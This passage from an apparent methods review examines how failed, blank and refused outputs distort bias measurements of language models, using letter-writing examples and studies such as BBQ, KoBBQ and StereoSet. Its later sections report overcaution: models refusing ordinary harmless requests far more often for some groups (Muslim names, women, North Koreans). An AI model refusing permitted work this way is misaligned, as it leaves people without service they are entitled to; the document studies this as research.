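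These bounds require no assumption about who fails, but they apply to a different quantity, the gap there would be if every letter existed. That quantity makes sense when a low token limit cut off the missing letters, because the researcher could raise the limit and measure it. It makes less sense for a refusal, since there may be no particular letter that the model would otherwise have written.

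### Extreme assumptions in a real study

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tried extreme fillings on a large set of real answers. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals, such as "Is this a healthy choice?" Each item appeared either alone or after a series of earlier questions and answers, and Temkit measured how far the earlier answers shifted the verdict. The study did not concern demographic bias or documents, but its conversation history corresponds to the name in a letter study.

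Of 84,088 responses, 5,965 (7.09%) could not be read as yes or no. The rate varied with the history:

| What came before the item | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.71% |
| Mostly "no" answers | 6.29% |
| Mostly "yes" answers | 7.38% |
| An even mix | 6.96% |

Chance alone would almost never produce differences this large in so many responses. Many of the unreadable answers were conditional, beginning with phrases like "This depends on", and a model is presumably more likely to write such answers about borderline items. Temkit found that history had the most influence on borderline items, so the missing answers were probably not a random sample.

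The headline effect (the average shift divided by its standard deviation) was −0.17 when unreadable answers were dropped. Temkit then filled in all 5,965 of these answers in the way that shrank the effect most, which reduced it to −0.025. Filling them in the opposite way increased it to −0.32. (The appendix seems to swap the descriptions of the two fillings, but this doesn't change the range.) The effect stayed negative both times, but at −0.025 it would be tiny and would not pass the study's correction for multiple tests.

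Temkit considers both extremes implausible because every unreadable answer would have to shift the result in the same direction, and that seems right. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 68% of the unreadable answers. Leaving out Opus did not change the headline figure, but Qwen3 30B had even more unreadable answers.

The range is still a useful warning, because about 7% of the answers were missing and the average shift in the verdicts was only about five percentage points. When the missing share is larger than the effect, the missing outputs could account for most of the result. The same problem could arise with letters, where many differences in wording are also small.

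### Does pairing solve the problem?

A researcher could avoid these calculations by scoring only pairs in which both letters are valid, as the pain-management audit did with its treatment decisions. This is usually the best approach for the content gap, because it compares letters from the same biographies and doesn't assume monotonicity. In the example, it gives the correct answer of zero.

But the valid pairs may differ from the rest. Suppose the model treats men and women alike when the biography is strong, but gives women 0.3 and men 0.4 when it is thin. If it wrote every letter, the average penalty for women would be 0.05. With 25 of the women's thin letters missing, the valid pairs show a penalty of 0.033. If all 50 were missing, the valid pairs would show no penalty. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) describes the outputs left after refusals as "a self-selected scored population"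 for much the same reason.

Because of random sampling, the same biography may produce a valid letter on one attempt and not on another. If a biography produces a valid letter 90% of the time for Joseph and 50% of the time for Kelly, both letters will be valid in only about 45% of pairs. Averaging over valid pairs then gives that biography less than half the weight of one that always produces valid letters for both names. With repeated attempts, the researcher can instead average the scores of the valid letters for each name within each biography, take the difference, and give every biography the same weight. Biographies that never produce a valid letter for one of the names still drop out.

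A study that uses pairing should therefore report how many pairs it lost because only the man's letter was valid, how many because only the woman's was, and how many because neither was. In the example, the result would read "no difference in wording across 75 pairs; in the other 25, only the man received a letter". The 25 missing letters are the more important finding. Pairing also leaves each model with its own set of remaining biographies, which makes the models harder to compare.

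### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Yang and Ding (2018) share this worry, writing in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* that many bounds are too wide to be useful. For Job Corps, filling in missing wages with extreme values put the effect on log wages between −0.75 and 0.80, which means anything from roughly halving wages to roughly doubling them.

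However, the width depends on the method and the data. Lee's bounds for the same wages, four years after the start of the study, ran from −0.019 to 0.093, a range about a fourteenth as wide. It includes zero but excludes the loss of about 0.058 that Lee would have expected if the training had only delayed people's careers and taught them nothing. At week 90, the bounds were 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of people had no recorded wage. Lee's method trims according to the difference between the groups' rates, so a model that often fails can still have narrow bounds if it fails almost equally often for men and women. The method assumes monotonicity, and anyone who doubts that assumption has to accept the wider range.

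For extreme fillings, the width of the bounds is the sum of the two groups' failure rates multiplied by the range of the score. In the example, the width is 0.25, which is too wide to be helpful. In the pain-management audit, where about 0.12% of responses were invalid, it would be roughly a quarter of a percentage point for a yes-or-no decision. For models that rarely fail, even the most pessimistic bounds are easy to report and hard to dispute.

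Information about the biographies can narrow the bounds further. Suppose the researcher in the example knows which letters came from strong biographies. Within that half, both groups have 50 letters, so there is nothing to trim and the gap is zero. Within the thin half, men have 50 letters and women 25, so half of the men's letters must be trimmed, but all of them score 0.4, so it doesn't matter which. The bounds, which were 0 and 0.133, both become zero. Real biographies don't divide so clearly into two types, but using their length, occupation and number of listed achievements should still narrow the bounds somewhat. Lee shows that bounds calculated within such categories and then averaged are never wider than the original ones.

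Yang and Ding narrow their bounds with detailed records of patients' survival before and after the outcome is measured. The nearest equivalent for letters is a record of how often each biography fails over repeated attempts under each name. If a biography fails for Kelly once in 20 attempts, another attempt will usually produce a letter to score. If it fails all 20 times, there is probably no letter for Kelly, and the researcher should report it as missing.

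## Why a model that fails at the task can look unbiased

The distortions in the previous section came from failures that affected one group or one kind of biography more than others. A model can also get a low bias score by failing equally for everyone. If nine in ten outputs are blank or irrelevant, the model produces little relevant text in which it could treat Joseph and Kelly differently.

Suppose a small model and a large one take the same gender bias test, and the small one gets a lower bias score. It may be less biased, or it may have misunderstood the prompts and answered more or less at random. Random answers don't depend on anyone's gender, so the test would find no gender bias. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann et al., 2022) describes this problem as a lack of divergent validity, meaning that a measure tracks something it is not supposed to measure. The term comes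 from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence.

They make a related point with school arithmetic. Asking children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! separates the very good from the excellent, but it can't separate the weak from the average, who all score zero. A bias test that is too hard for a model has the same defect, except that on a bias test zero is the best score.

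Van der Wal and colleagues suggest checking for this by varying the difficulty of the task or the capability of the model and seeing whether the bias score changes. A correlation would not be conclusive, because a more capable model may really have learned more stereotypes. In *BBQ*, a multiple-choice benchmark, Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined wrong answers to questions that the text did not give enough information to answer. The share that fitted a stereotype rose from 56% for the weakest model to 77% for the strongest. This could be because the weaker models guessed more or because the stronger ones had absorbed more prejudice. For letters, a cleaner test is to keep the model fixed and change only how often it finishes the letter, for example by raising the token limit.

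The argument also holds only if the answers are actually random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases where a model had to choose between two groups and stated that it was choosing at random. Most of the models still favoured a particular group. A model with no basis for an answer may therefore look neutral or fall back on a stereotype, and the only way to tell which is to check its answers.

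### Diluting the gap or losing precision

For letters, the size of the effect depends on what the researcher does with the failures. Suppose a model has the same validity rate $V$ for men and women, and the researcher scores everything, including the invalid texts. Let $\bar{s}_m$ and $\bar{s}_w$ be the average scores of the valid letters, and let the invalid texts average $c$ for both groups. The measured gap is

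$$\left[V\bar{s}_m + (1-V)c\right] - \left[V\bar{s}_w + (1-V)c\right] = V(\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_w)$$

The measured gap is the content gap multiplied by the validity rate, because the invalid texts cancel out. If the content gap is 0.10, a model that always writes the letter has a measured gap of 0.10. A model that writes it a quarter of the time has a measured gap of 0.025, although its letters are just as biased.

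The assumption that invalid texts score alike for both groups is safe for blank pages but less safe for loops, because a model could get stuck repeating "Kelly is caring" and "Joseph is a leader". Ryu and colleagues also found that damaged text can make a judge more likely to give a biased verdict, so failures sometimes widen the measured gap instead of narrowing it.

Dropping the invalid texts avoids the dilution. If the failures are unrelated to the score, the expected gap is still 0.10. But with $n$ requests per group, only $nV$ letters remain, and the standard error of the gap is

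$$\sqrt{\frac{v_m + v_w}{nV}}$$

where $v_m$ and $v_w$ are the variances of the scores. At a validity rate of 25%, the standard error is twice what it would be at 100%.

The table shows this effect in a hypothetical study with 100 requests per group. Valid letters score an average of 0.65 for men and 0.55 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and blank pages score zero.

| | All letters valid | 25% valid, blanks dropped | 25% valid, blanks scored |
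|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Standard error | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.043 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a significant result | About 65% | About 21% | About 9% |

A researcher studying the failing model would therefore report "no significant gender bias" about four times in five if they dropped the blanks, and more often if they scored them. Sending four times as many requests would restore the precision lost by dropping the blanks, but scoring them would still dilute the gap to 0.025, however many requests the researcher sent.

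### The same bias with different test statistics

In their 2023 letter study, Wan and colleagues compared the share of agentic sentences in men's and women's letters. The test statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error, was 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. The study uses these numbers to show that both models are biased, but someone choosing between the models could easily be misled into thinking that Alpaca is less biased.

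But ChatGPT's figure comes from 6,028 letters and Alpaca's from the 4,228 that passed the filter. When the gap and the spread of scores stay the same, the statistic grows with the square root of the number of letters. With as many letters as ChatGPT, Alpaca's would have been about

$$8.42 \times \sqrt{\frac{6028}{4228}} \approx 10.05$$

The missing letters account for about four fifths of the difference between the models. The other 0.42 is well within chance, since a statistic like this varies by about one from sample to sample. Dividing each gap by the spread of the scores removes the effect of sample size. The result is about 0.27 for ChatGPT and, if Alpaca's remaining letters were split evenly between men and women, about 0.26 for Alpaca, so the two models are practically the same on this measure.

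The study dropped Vicuna because only 8.49% of its outputs passed. Including it would have made the contrast more extreme. If its letters had been exactly as biased as ChatGPT's, its statistic would have been about 3.05.

Sample size doesn't explain every difference in the study. For positive sentiment, the statistics were 5.93 for ChatGPT and 1.47 for Alpaca, and rescaling raises Alpaca's only to about 1.76. For formality, Alpaca's statistic was higher than ChatGPT's, 3.04 against 1.48, even though Alpaca had fewer letters. Rescaling corrects only for the number of letters. If the filter removed different kinds of biography for men and women, the gap measured for Alpaca may be wrong, for the reasons given in the previous section.

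### Benchmarks that build competence into the score

Two older benchmarks include a model's task performance in its score. A letter study could use either scoring formula, although neither benchmark involves writing documents.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives models a context with three possible completions. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (meaningless). The language-modelling score, $lms$, is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the meaningless one. The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal.

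A model that chooses at random gets that ideal 50. Nadeem and colleagues therefore combined the two scores:

$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

The formula was designed so that a perfect model gets 100, a model that always prefers stereotypes (or always their opposites) gets 0, and a random model gets 50. The random model's stereotype score is ideal, but its language-modelling score of 50 halves the result.

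The cost is that a single number now mixes two different faults. A model that never picks "fish" but prefers the stereotype three times in four also gets 50:

$$100 \times \frac{25}{50} = 50$$

The combined score alone doesn't distinguish this strongly biased model from one that fails the task completely. The formula also treats a preference for stereotypes the same as an equally strong preference for their opposites.

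How heavily the score penalizes bias relative to incompetence is also fairly arbitrary. Squaring the fraction would still meet all three conditions, but the biased model would drop to 25 while the random one stayed at 50, so the two would no longer tie.

BBQ takes a different approach. Each question names two people from different groups and offers three answers: one person, the other person, or a phrase meaning "unknown". In one example a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. In the ambiguous version, the text does not reveal this, so "unknown" is correct. In the clear version, an added sentence supplies the answer. A paired question asks who is good at maths, so that a model can't look biased merely because it names girls more often. The score for clear questions is

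$$B = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1$$

BBQ's bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent lean. For ambiguous questions, BBQ multiplies this score by one minus the accuracy. Parrish and colleagues do this because they consider biased answers more harmful when they happen more often. A model that answers "unknown" 99 times and gives one stereotyped answer should not get the worst possible score.

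This is sensible, but it does not correct for guessing. A model that picks at random between the girl and the boy fits the stereotype half the time, so $B$ is zero before and after the multiplication. The multiplication can also give the same score to a model that is rarely wrong but always follows the stereotype when it is, and to one that is always wrong but follows the stereotype only slightly more often than it goes against it. For example, a model that correctly answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives stereotyped answers to the other ten scores $0.10 \times 1 = 0.10$. A model that never answers "unknown", and gives 55 answers that fit the stereotype and 45 that go against it, scores $1 \times 0.10 = 0.10$.

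For clear questions, leaving "unknown" out of the denominator recreates the complete-case problem. A model that answers "unknown" to 96 of 100 questions is scored on only four answers. If it always answers "unknown", its score is undefined because the denominator is zero.

These choices are still in use. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a multiple-choice test in the same format, scales its bias score by the share of answers other than "unknown". It also excludes "unknown" answers when it calculates accuracy on clear questions, so a model that answers "unknown" to 95 of 100 clear questions and gets the other five right is 100% accurate. *ImplicitBBQ* justifies this exclusion by saying that needless "unknown" answers reflect poor reasoning rather than bias. That is a fair reason to exclude them from a bias score, but it seems a poor reason to exclude them from accuracy.

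### A failing model that scored better than GPT-4

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) adapted BBQ to Korean in *KoBBQ* and tested six models. Their score for ambiguous questions is the share of answers that fit a stereotype minus the share that go against it, which is equivalent to the BBQ score. Only wrong answers can raise it, so it can't exceed the error rate. The last column shows each score divided by the model's error rate, calculated from their figures.

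| Model | Correct answers | Bias score | Highest possible score | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoAlpaca | 17.3% | 0.017 | 0.827 | 2% |
| Claude-v1 | 27.0% | 0.258 | 0.730 | 35% |
| Claude-v2 | 55.0% | 0.156 | 0.450 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.9% | 0.165 | 0.381 | 43% |
| CLOVA-X | 86.0% | 0.058 | 0.140 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 96.5% | 0.026 | 0.035 | 73% |

KoAlpaca had the lowest bias score, although it got 83% of the questions wrong. Jin and colleagues attribute the low bias score to the model's tendency to choose at random between the two people. KoAlpaca also had the highest share of answers that matched none of the options (9.8%), which they excluded before scoring.

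Sorting by the last column instead would also be misleading, because it would make GPT-4 look the worst by far. Most of GPT-4's mistakes leaned towards a stereotype, but it made so few that a user would rarely have seen one. The score and its share of the maximum measure different things, and neither can be interpreted without the accuracy. Jin and colleagues therefore report the accuracy and the highest possible score next to each bias score.

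Poor performance hides bias only when the errors are close to random. Claude-v1 was nearly as inaccurate as KoAlpaca on these questions, yet it had the highest bias score of the six models.

### Vacuous neutrality

Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, gave this kind of misleading result a name. Vacuous neutrality is a low bias score that comes from random guessing, blanket abstention, always choosing the same option or some other shortcut, rather than from sound reasoning. They tested nine models with between 0.5 and 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small enough for some phones and laptops. The models answered BBQ's multiple-choice questions and went through four stages:

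1. Bias: is the BBQ score close to zero?
2. Usefulness: does the model choose the right answers?
3. Ambiguity: does it answer "unknown" about as often as it should, and otherwise choose between the two groups in balance?
4. Position: does it choose the first, second and third options about as often as they are correct?

All nine models passed the first stage, with bias scores mostly within 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. They would all have looked acceptable if judged on bias alone.

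The second stage removed five models. The three Qwen models had bias scores nearest to zero, but their F1 score on ambiguous questions was only about 16%, lower than guessing would give. (F1 combines how many of a model's choices are right with how many of the right answers it finds.) If the F1 score is an average over the three answer letters, a model that guesses evenly gets about 33%, and a model that always answers "A" gets about 17%. The largest Qwen model may have been doing something close to the latter, since Manduru and Domeniconi also found that its answers were far from evenly spread over the three positions.

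In questions about disability, that model also chose the group that the stereotype targets about 154 times as often as the other group. A preference this lopsided can still produce a bias score near zero because BBQ pairs its questions. If a model names the man in the wheelchair both when asked who failed to understand the discussion and when asked who understood it well, one answer fits the stereotype and the other goes against it. The two answers cancel out in the score, as Parrish and colleagues intended. They describe a preference for one group regardless of the question as a kind of bias, but not the kind BBQ measures.

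Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B passed the second stage and failed the third. Gemma chose one of the two people when it should have answered "unknown", while Llama's answers favoured stereotypes in some categories and went against them in others. Only Microsoft's two Phi models, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, passed all four stages. All four models had looked broadly acceptable on StereoSet.

The stages involve a good deal of judgement. Llama passed the test of usefulness although its F1 score was below 9% on ambiguous questions about age and nationality, apparently because it did well once the text supplied the answer. A range of 15 points is a generous definition of low bias. Gemma 3 1B scored 12.2 on ambiguous questions about physical appearance and 14.4 on clear ones, which is a consistent lean towards stereotypes. The result for Qwen doesn't depend on the exact thresholds, though. Its answers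 were wrong so often that a bias score near zero is almost no evidence of how biased they would be if it could do the task.

### Larger models and longer documents

Manduru and Domeniconi limit their conclusions to small open models and question answering. Outright guessing on questions like these is probably rare among larger models by now. GPT-4 already answered 96.5% of the ambiguous Korean questions correctly in 2023.

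A model can also lose only part of its competence, which makes the effect on its bias score harder to interpret. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) gave ten models with 7 to 11 billion parameters the same stereotype test in eight languages, measuring which of two continuations each model gave a higher probability. Every model had a lower average bias score in every other language than in English. The stereotyped continuation had the higher probability on 63% of items in English and 51% in Swahili. The models' score for telling sensible continuations from irrelevant ones also fell, from 0.68 in English to 0.57 in Swahili.

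Guessing does not seem to fully explain this result, although it looks like the capability problem again. Scores on individual items stayed as far from neutral as they were in English. When Kumar reworded items within Hindi, a language with one of the largest drops, the old and new scores correlated at 0.84, which random answers would not produce. The models had definite preferences in Hindi, but these followed the English pattern only weakly and largely cancelled out in the average. An average score near neutral can therefore come from a model that has no preferences, is guessing, or has preferences that point in different directions.

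Some studies avoid missing answers by not asking the model to write them. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, took whichever option the model rated most likely, so every multiple-choice question had an answer. They note that dropping unreadable answers can bias comparisons between models, and their method prevents that. However, it also records a full set of answers for a model that could not have written them.

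Some of those answers are close to random. Hua and colleagues compressed ten models to save memory and asked them the same questions again. On BBQ, the models changed 21% of the answers they had been least certain about, whereas on most of the tests they rarely changed confident answers. The average bias scores on BBQ hardly changed.

Guessing is less of a problem in a letter-writing study than in a multiple-choice test. On a multiple-choice test, a guess looks the same as a considered answer, but a model that can't write a letter usually produces something a reader would recognise as a failure. The researcher can count the blank and repetitive outputs, and a validity rate of 25% is a clear reason to be cautious about the bias score reported with it.

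Other forms of vacuous neutrality do have equivalents in documents. A model that abstains from every question resembles one that refuses to write any letters, and a model that always answers "A" resembles one that ignores the biography and writes everyone the same short letter with the name changed. Those letters could pass all six tests of validity, and the content gap would be zero. The model would treat candidates equally, but only by leaving out everything that distinguishes them. To detect this, a researcher could check whether letters based on strong biographies score higher than letters based on thin ones. If they don't, the lack of a difference between Joseph and Kelly is weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

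### Does a failing model do any biased harm?

One might reply that none of this matters to the people described, because a model that writes nothing about Kelly can't demean her. *ImplicitBBQ* similarly treats a model that always answers "unknown" as showing no bias in its behaviour. Parrish and colleagues' view that frequent bias is worse than rare bias also supports this reply. By this reasoning, the diluted gap of 0.025 is the correct figure, because it measures how much biased wording the model produces per request.

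The reply is largely right about portrayal if people give up after a failure. If each manager in the example makes one request and three quarters of them get a blank page, the model produces fewer biased letters than a model that always succeeds.

But a manager who needs a reference will probably ask again. At a validity rate of 25%, getting a letter takes four attempts on average. Once every manager has one, the letters differ by the full 0.10, despite the earlier blank pages.

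The reply is also wrong about how well the model serves people. A model that fails three times in four serves Joseph and Kelly equally badly. That isn't discrimination, but both may miss a deadline because of it, and a bias score of 0.025 doesn't measure that harm.

The reply also doesn't support the claim that the failing model is fairer. People use such claims to choose a model for work they want done, so the letters that matter are the ones it finishes. The low score may also be temporary. If the blanks came from a token limit, raising the limit could increase the validity rate from 25% to 100%, and the measured gap would rise from 0.025 to 0.10 without any change in how the model writes about women.

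## Refusals as missing documents and as unequal service

Raising a token limit can fix blank pages, but it doesn't stop a model from refusing, which also leaves the manager without a letter. Refusals are harder to judge because some are correct, such as refusing to vouch for a medical licence that Kelly doesn't hold. But a model can also refuse an ordinary request, and it may do so more often for women than for men.

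### Which refusals are mistakes?

Some questions have no acceptable direct answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) gives the example of a bias test that asks whether a particular person should receive an organ, where refusing to answer is probably right.

Counterfactual pairs make some refusals easier to judge. When two requests differ only in the name, a good reason to refuse one is nearly always a good reason to refuse the other. If a model consistently writes Joseph's letter and refuses to write Kelly's, at least one response is wrong, even if the researcher can't tell which. The exception is a cue that changes the relevant facts, such as a person's nationality, which can make sanctions law relevant.

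Which group loses from unequal refusals depends on the request. For ordinary documents, the group with the most refusals is worse off, because a model that refuses to write Kelly's reference gives her and her manager worse service. For harmful requests, such as an insulting essay about women, a refusal protects the group being insulted, so the group with the fewest refusals is worse off. A study that pools the two kinds of request could find equal refusal rates for two groups even when one of them gets both worse service and less protection.

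### Refusals of harmful requests

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for abusive text, such as an essay on why members of some group shouldn't have important roles in technology firms, and left the group blank. They filled in each of 41 groups defined by nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran Gemini once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with it on.

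Four sets of responses and four attributes gave 16 tests for differences between groups. All but one, gender for GPT-4o, were statistically significant. Across the models, refusals were most common when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender. They were least common for Americans, Canadians, French people, Taoists, and men and women not described as transgender.

With this many prompts, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 (the group makes no difference to the response) to 1. The values calculated from the published test statistics range from about 0.10 to 0.33 for the 15 significant results, a weak to moderate association.

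Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combinations of identities on half of the templates. When they combined an often-refused identity with a rarely refused one, the refusal rate was usually close to that of the often-refused identity.

These models protected French people less well than they protected Mexicans. That is a real inequality, but it is not evidence that the models would refuse to write a reference for a Mexican job candidate.

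Whether a model refuses a borderline request can depend on who is asking as well as on the target. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared requests for jokes with and without a description of the speaker. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 percentage points more often when the speaker was described as straight than when the request didn't describe the speaker.

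How often a model refuses harmful requests does not seem to predict how often it refuses ordinary ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1% on both.

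They also point out that a group will have a higher refusal rate if more of the prompts about it are hostile, even if the model treats every group alike. Their remedy is to calculate each group's refusal rate separately for harmless and harmful prompts, then average the two with the same weights for every group. A paired letter study doesn't need this correction because it uses the same prompts for both names.

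### Refusals of ordinary requests

In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models on harmless fill-in-the-blank sentences. They wrote sentences that touched on stereotypes Meta had already tried to remove from the models' output, but without naming any group, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to [BLANK]". They inserted names associated with different groups, ran 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models (including an older Llama for comparison), and labelled all 21,504 outputs by hand.

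| Llama 2 model | Refusals, Muslim names | Refusals, White names |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22% | 2% |
| 13B | 27% | 4% |
| 70B | 40% | 26% |

These figures leave out "harmful refusals", in which the explanation contained a stereotype. When a prompt said that Mohammed had just signed up his children for something, the largest model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence. When the prompt named John instead, it suggested an art class. Such refusals made up another 9% of the smallest model's outputs for Muslim names and none for White names. Yet a toxicity classifier of the kind Meta had used scored every output as non-toxic, presumably because the refusals were polite.

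The Llama 2 models are now old, and the prompts deliberately touched on stereotypes, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models respond when asked for letters. Later studies have still found uneven refusals. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all the harmless prompts in a set about minority groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. It refused only 0.5% of a different set of harmless prompts, based on Wikipedia. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave the same model political questions from users with a stated biography. On the first attempt, it refused 43% of questions from Indigenous users and between 25% and 31% of those from users of every other race.

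*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* reports a much larger difference for a more capable model. Without extra instructions, GPT-5 refused 11.52% of prompts about women and 0.59% of prompts about men. The prompts were sentence openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so". Some invite a stereotype, so refusing them may be sensible, but the same reasoning applies to the versions about men.

The study dropped these refusals before scoring. It argues that the remaining texts about women are the less harmful ones, so its results understate the true difference. That is plausible, but the refusals could also have affected the results in other ways. One of its main findings is that 7.0% of the texts about men named breast cancer and none of those about women did. Refusals removed more than 7.0% of the texts about women, so they could in principle account for the whole difference.

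The closest evidence on everyday documents comes from *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*. Thirteen models each received 300 requests for short persuasive messages, such as one asking a male or female co-worker to swap shifts. No model refused any request, which puts each model's true refusal rate for such requests below about 1%. Reference letters are similar enough that refusals may be equally rare for most current models.

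The same models also wrote political arguments aimed at a male or a female audience. Ten of them almost never refused, but the other three did so often:

| Model | Female audience | Male audience | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% | 15.3 ± 9.4 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 53.3% | 10.7 ± 11.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% | 6.0 ± 11.2 points |

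The margins assume the two groups of 150 requests are independent, and only GPT-5's difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. A company might have good reasons to make its model refuse to tailor political arguments to one sex, but those reasons would apply to men and women equally. The study reports these rates in an appendix and excludes the three models from its analysis of the arguments, so its main results for political arguments don't show the difference.

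### Putting the refusals back

Researchers often filter out refusals because a bias score for "I can't assist with that request" would be meaningless. Kashif and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the refusals.

They built two sets of prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. One set asked for opinions, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person or working with them. The other asked what action to take, for instance on a request for housing assistance. Three small models (Gemma 3 with 4.3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Mistral with 7.2 billion) each answered 120 prompts per set, for a total of 360 responses per set.

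The researchers confirmed 154 refusals, all of them from Llama 3.1.

| Prompts | Llama's refusals, North Korean | Llama's refusals, American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

They then scored the responses twice, with and without the refusals, using seven instruments. Two were word lists: Bias-Lexicon, which contains 2,122 terms, and HurtLex, which contains hateful and hurtful words. The third was toxic-bert, a trained classifier, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

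The next table gives the ratio of the bias score for responses about North Koreans to the score for responses about Americans. A ratio above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in the responses about North Koreans. Each arrow goes from the ratio without refusals to the ratio with them.

| Instrument | Refusals flagged as biased (opinions, actions) | Ratio for opinions | Ratio for actions |
|---|---|---|---|
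| Bias-Lexicon | 1.6%, 3.3% | 2.16 → 1.95 | 0.98 → 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 100%, 100% | 0.79 → 1.18 | 0.92 → 1.50 |
| toxic-bert | 0%, 0% | Not informative | Not informative |
| Gemma 3 4.3B as judge | 85.7%, 69.2% | Near 1 both times | Near 1 both times |
| Gemma 3 1B as judge | 98.4%, 98.9% | Near 1 both times | Near 1 both times |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 14.3%, 8.8% | 2.38 → 2.03 | 6.19 → 4.88 |
| Mistral 7.2B as judge | 1.6%, 0% | 4.96 → 3.78 | Undefined (no responses flagged) |

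Bias-Lexicon and the Llama and Mistral judges rated most refusals as unbiased. Including the refusals therefore made the models look less biased against North Koreans, although Llama had refused far more of the prompts about them.

HurtLex is only an apparent exception. Its ratio rose because the program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the HurtLex list. Every refusal therefore contained a listed word, which counted heavily because the refusals were short. With "can" removed from the list, HurtLex's ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97.

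The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, so their verdicts couldn't distinguish between the groups.

### Why reading one response at a time is not enough

A model can refuse a prompt about a North Korean and a prompt about an American in exactly the same words. A difference between the two groups' refusal rates appears only across many responses, so a judge that reads one response at a time can't detect it, however accurate the judge is.

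Averaging the scores afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Refusals that score zero dilute a group's average just as blank pages do, but by a different amount for each group. If $r_g$ is the refusal rate for group $g$ and $a_g$ is the average bias score of its answers, the ratio between the groups' overall scores $S_g$ is

$$\frac{S_N}{S_A} = \frac{1-r_N}{1-r_A} \times \frac{a_N}{a_A}$$

where $N$ stands for North Korean and $A$ for American. The more often the models refuse prompts about North Koreans, the smaller the measured bias against them. In the action set, 122 of 180 responses about North Koreans were answers, compared with 147 of 180 about Americans. The first fraction is therefore 0.83, and multiplying it by Bias-Lexicon's original ratio of 0.98 gives 0.81, the ratio that Kashif and colleagues found.

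If an instrument gave every refusal a high bias score, the group with more refusals would get a higher average, as happened with HurtLex. The instrument could therefore detect the disparity indirectly, but the average would mix bias in the answers with the number of refusals and count justified refusals as bias. Counting refusals for each group is simpler and easier to interpret.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals as possible harms, and in ten of them its explanation described the refusal as unequal service. It gave the same explanation for some refusals of American prompts, since it had no way to compare the two groups.

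### One apostrophe and 20 missing refusals

Reporting refusals by group requires a reliable way to find them. Kashif and colleagues searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and also flagged any response shorter than 50 characters. In the action set, 20 of Llama's refusals of North Korean prompts had a curly apostrophe in "can't", while the search pattern had a straight one. Without a correction, the filter would have treated these refusals as answers.

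The filter would then have found 38 refusals of North Korean prompts instead of 58. The number for American prompts would have stayed at 33, so the ratio would have dropped from 1.76 to 1.15. A difference of about eight percentage points could easily arise by chance with 60 responses per group, so the filter would have hidden a very large disparity.

The filter also made the opposite error. In the opinion set, it flagged four full answers that contained a refusal phrase in the middle. All four were about North Koreans, and two came from Llama. Counting those two as refusals would have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25.

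Converting all apostrophes to one form before searching fixes the larger error, and reading the flagged responses fixes the smaller one. Neither step would catch a refusal worded in an unexpected way. Kashif and colleagues searched the responses the filter had not flagged for other refusal phrases and found none, but did not check a random sample.

### How far the result extends

Only one of the three models refused anything, so the study can't show how common the problem is. All three were small and quantized (compressed to use less memory), and larger models may behave differently. The researchers also designed the prompts to bring out bias, so the refusal rates are much higher than people would see in normal use.

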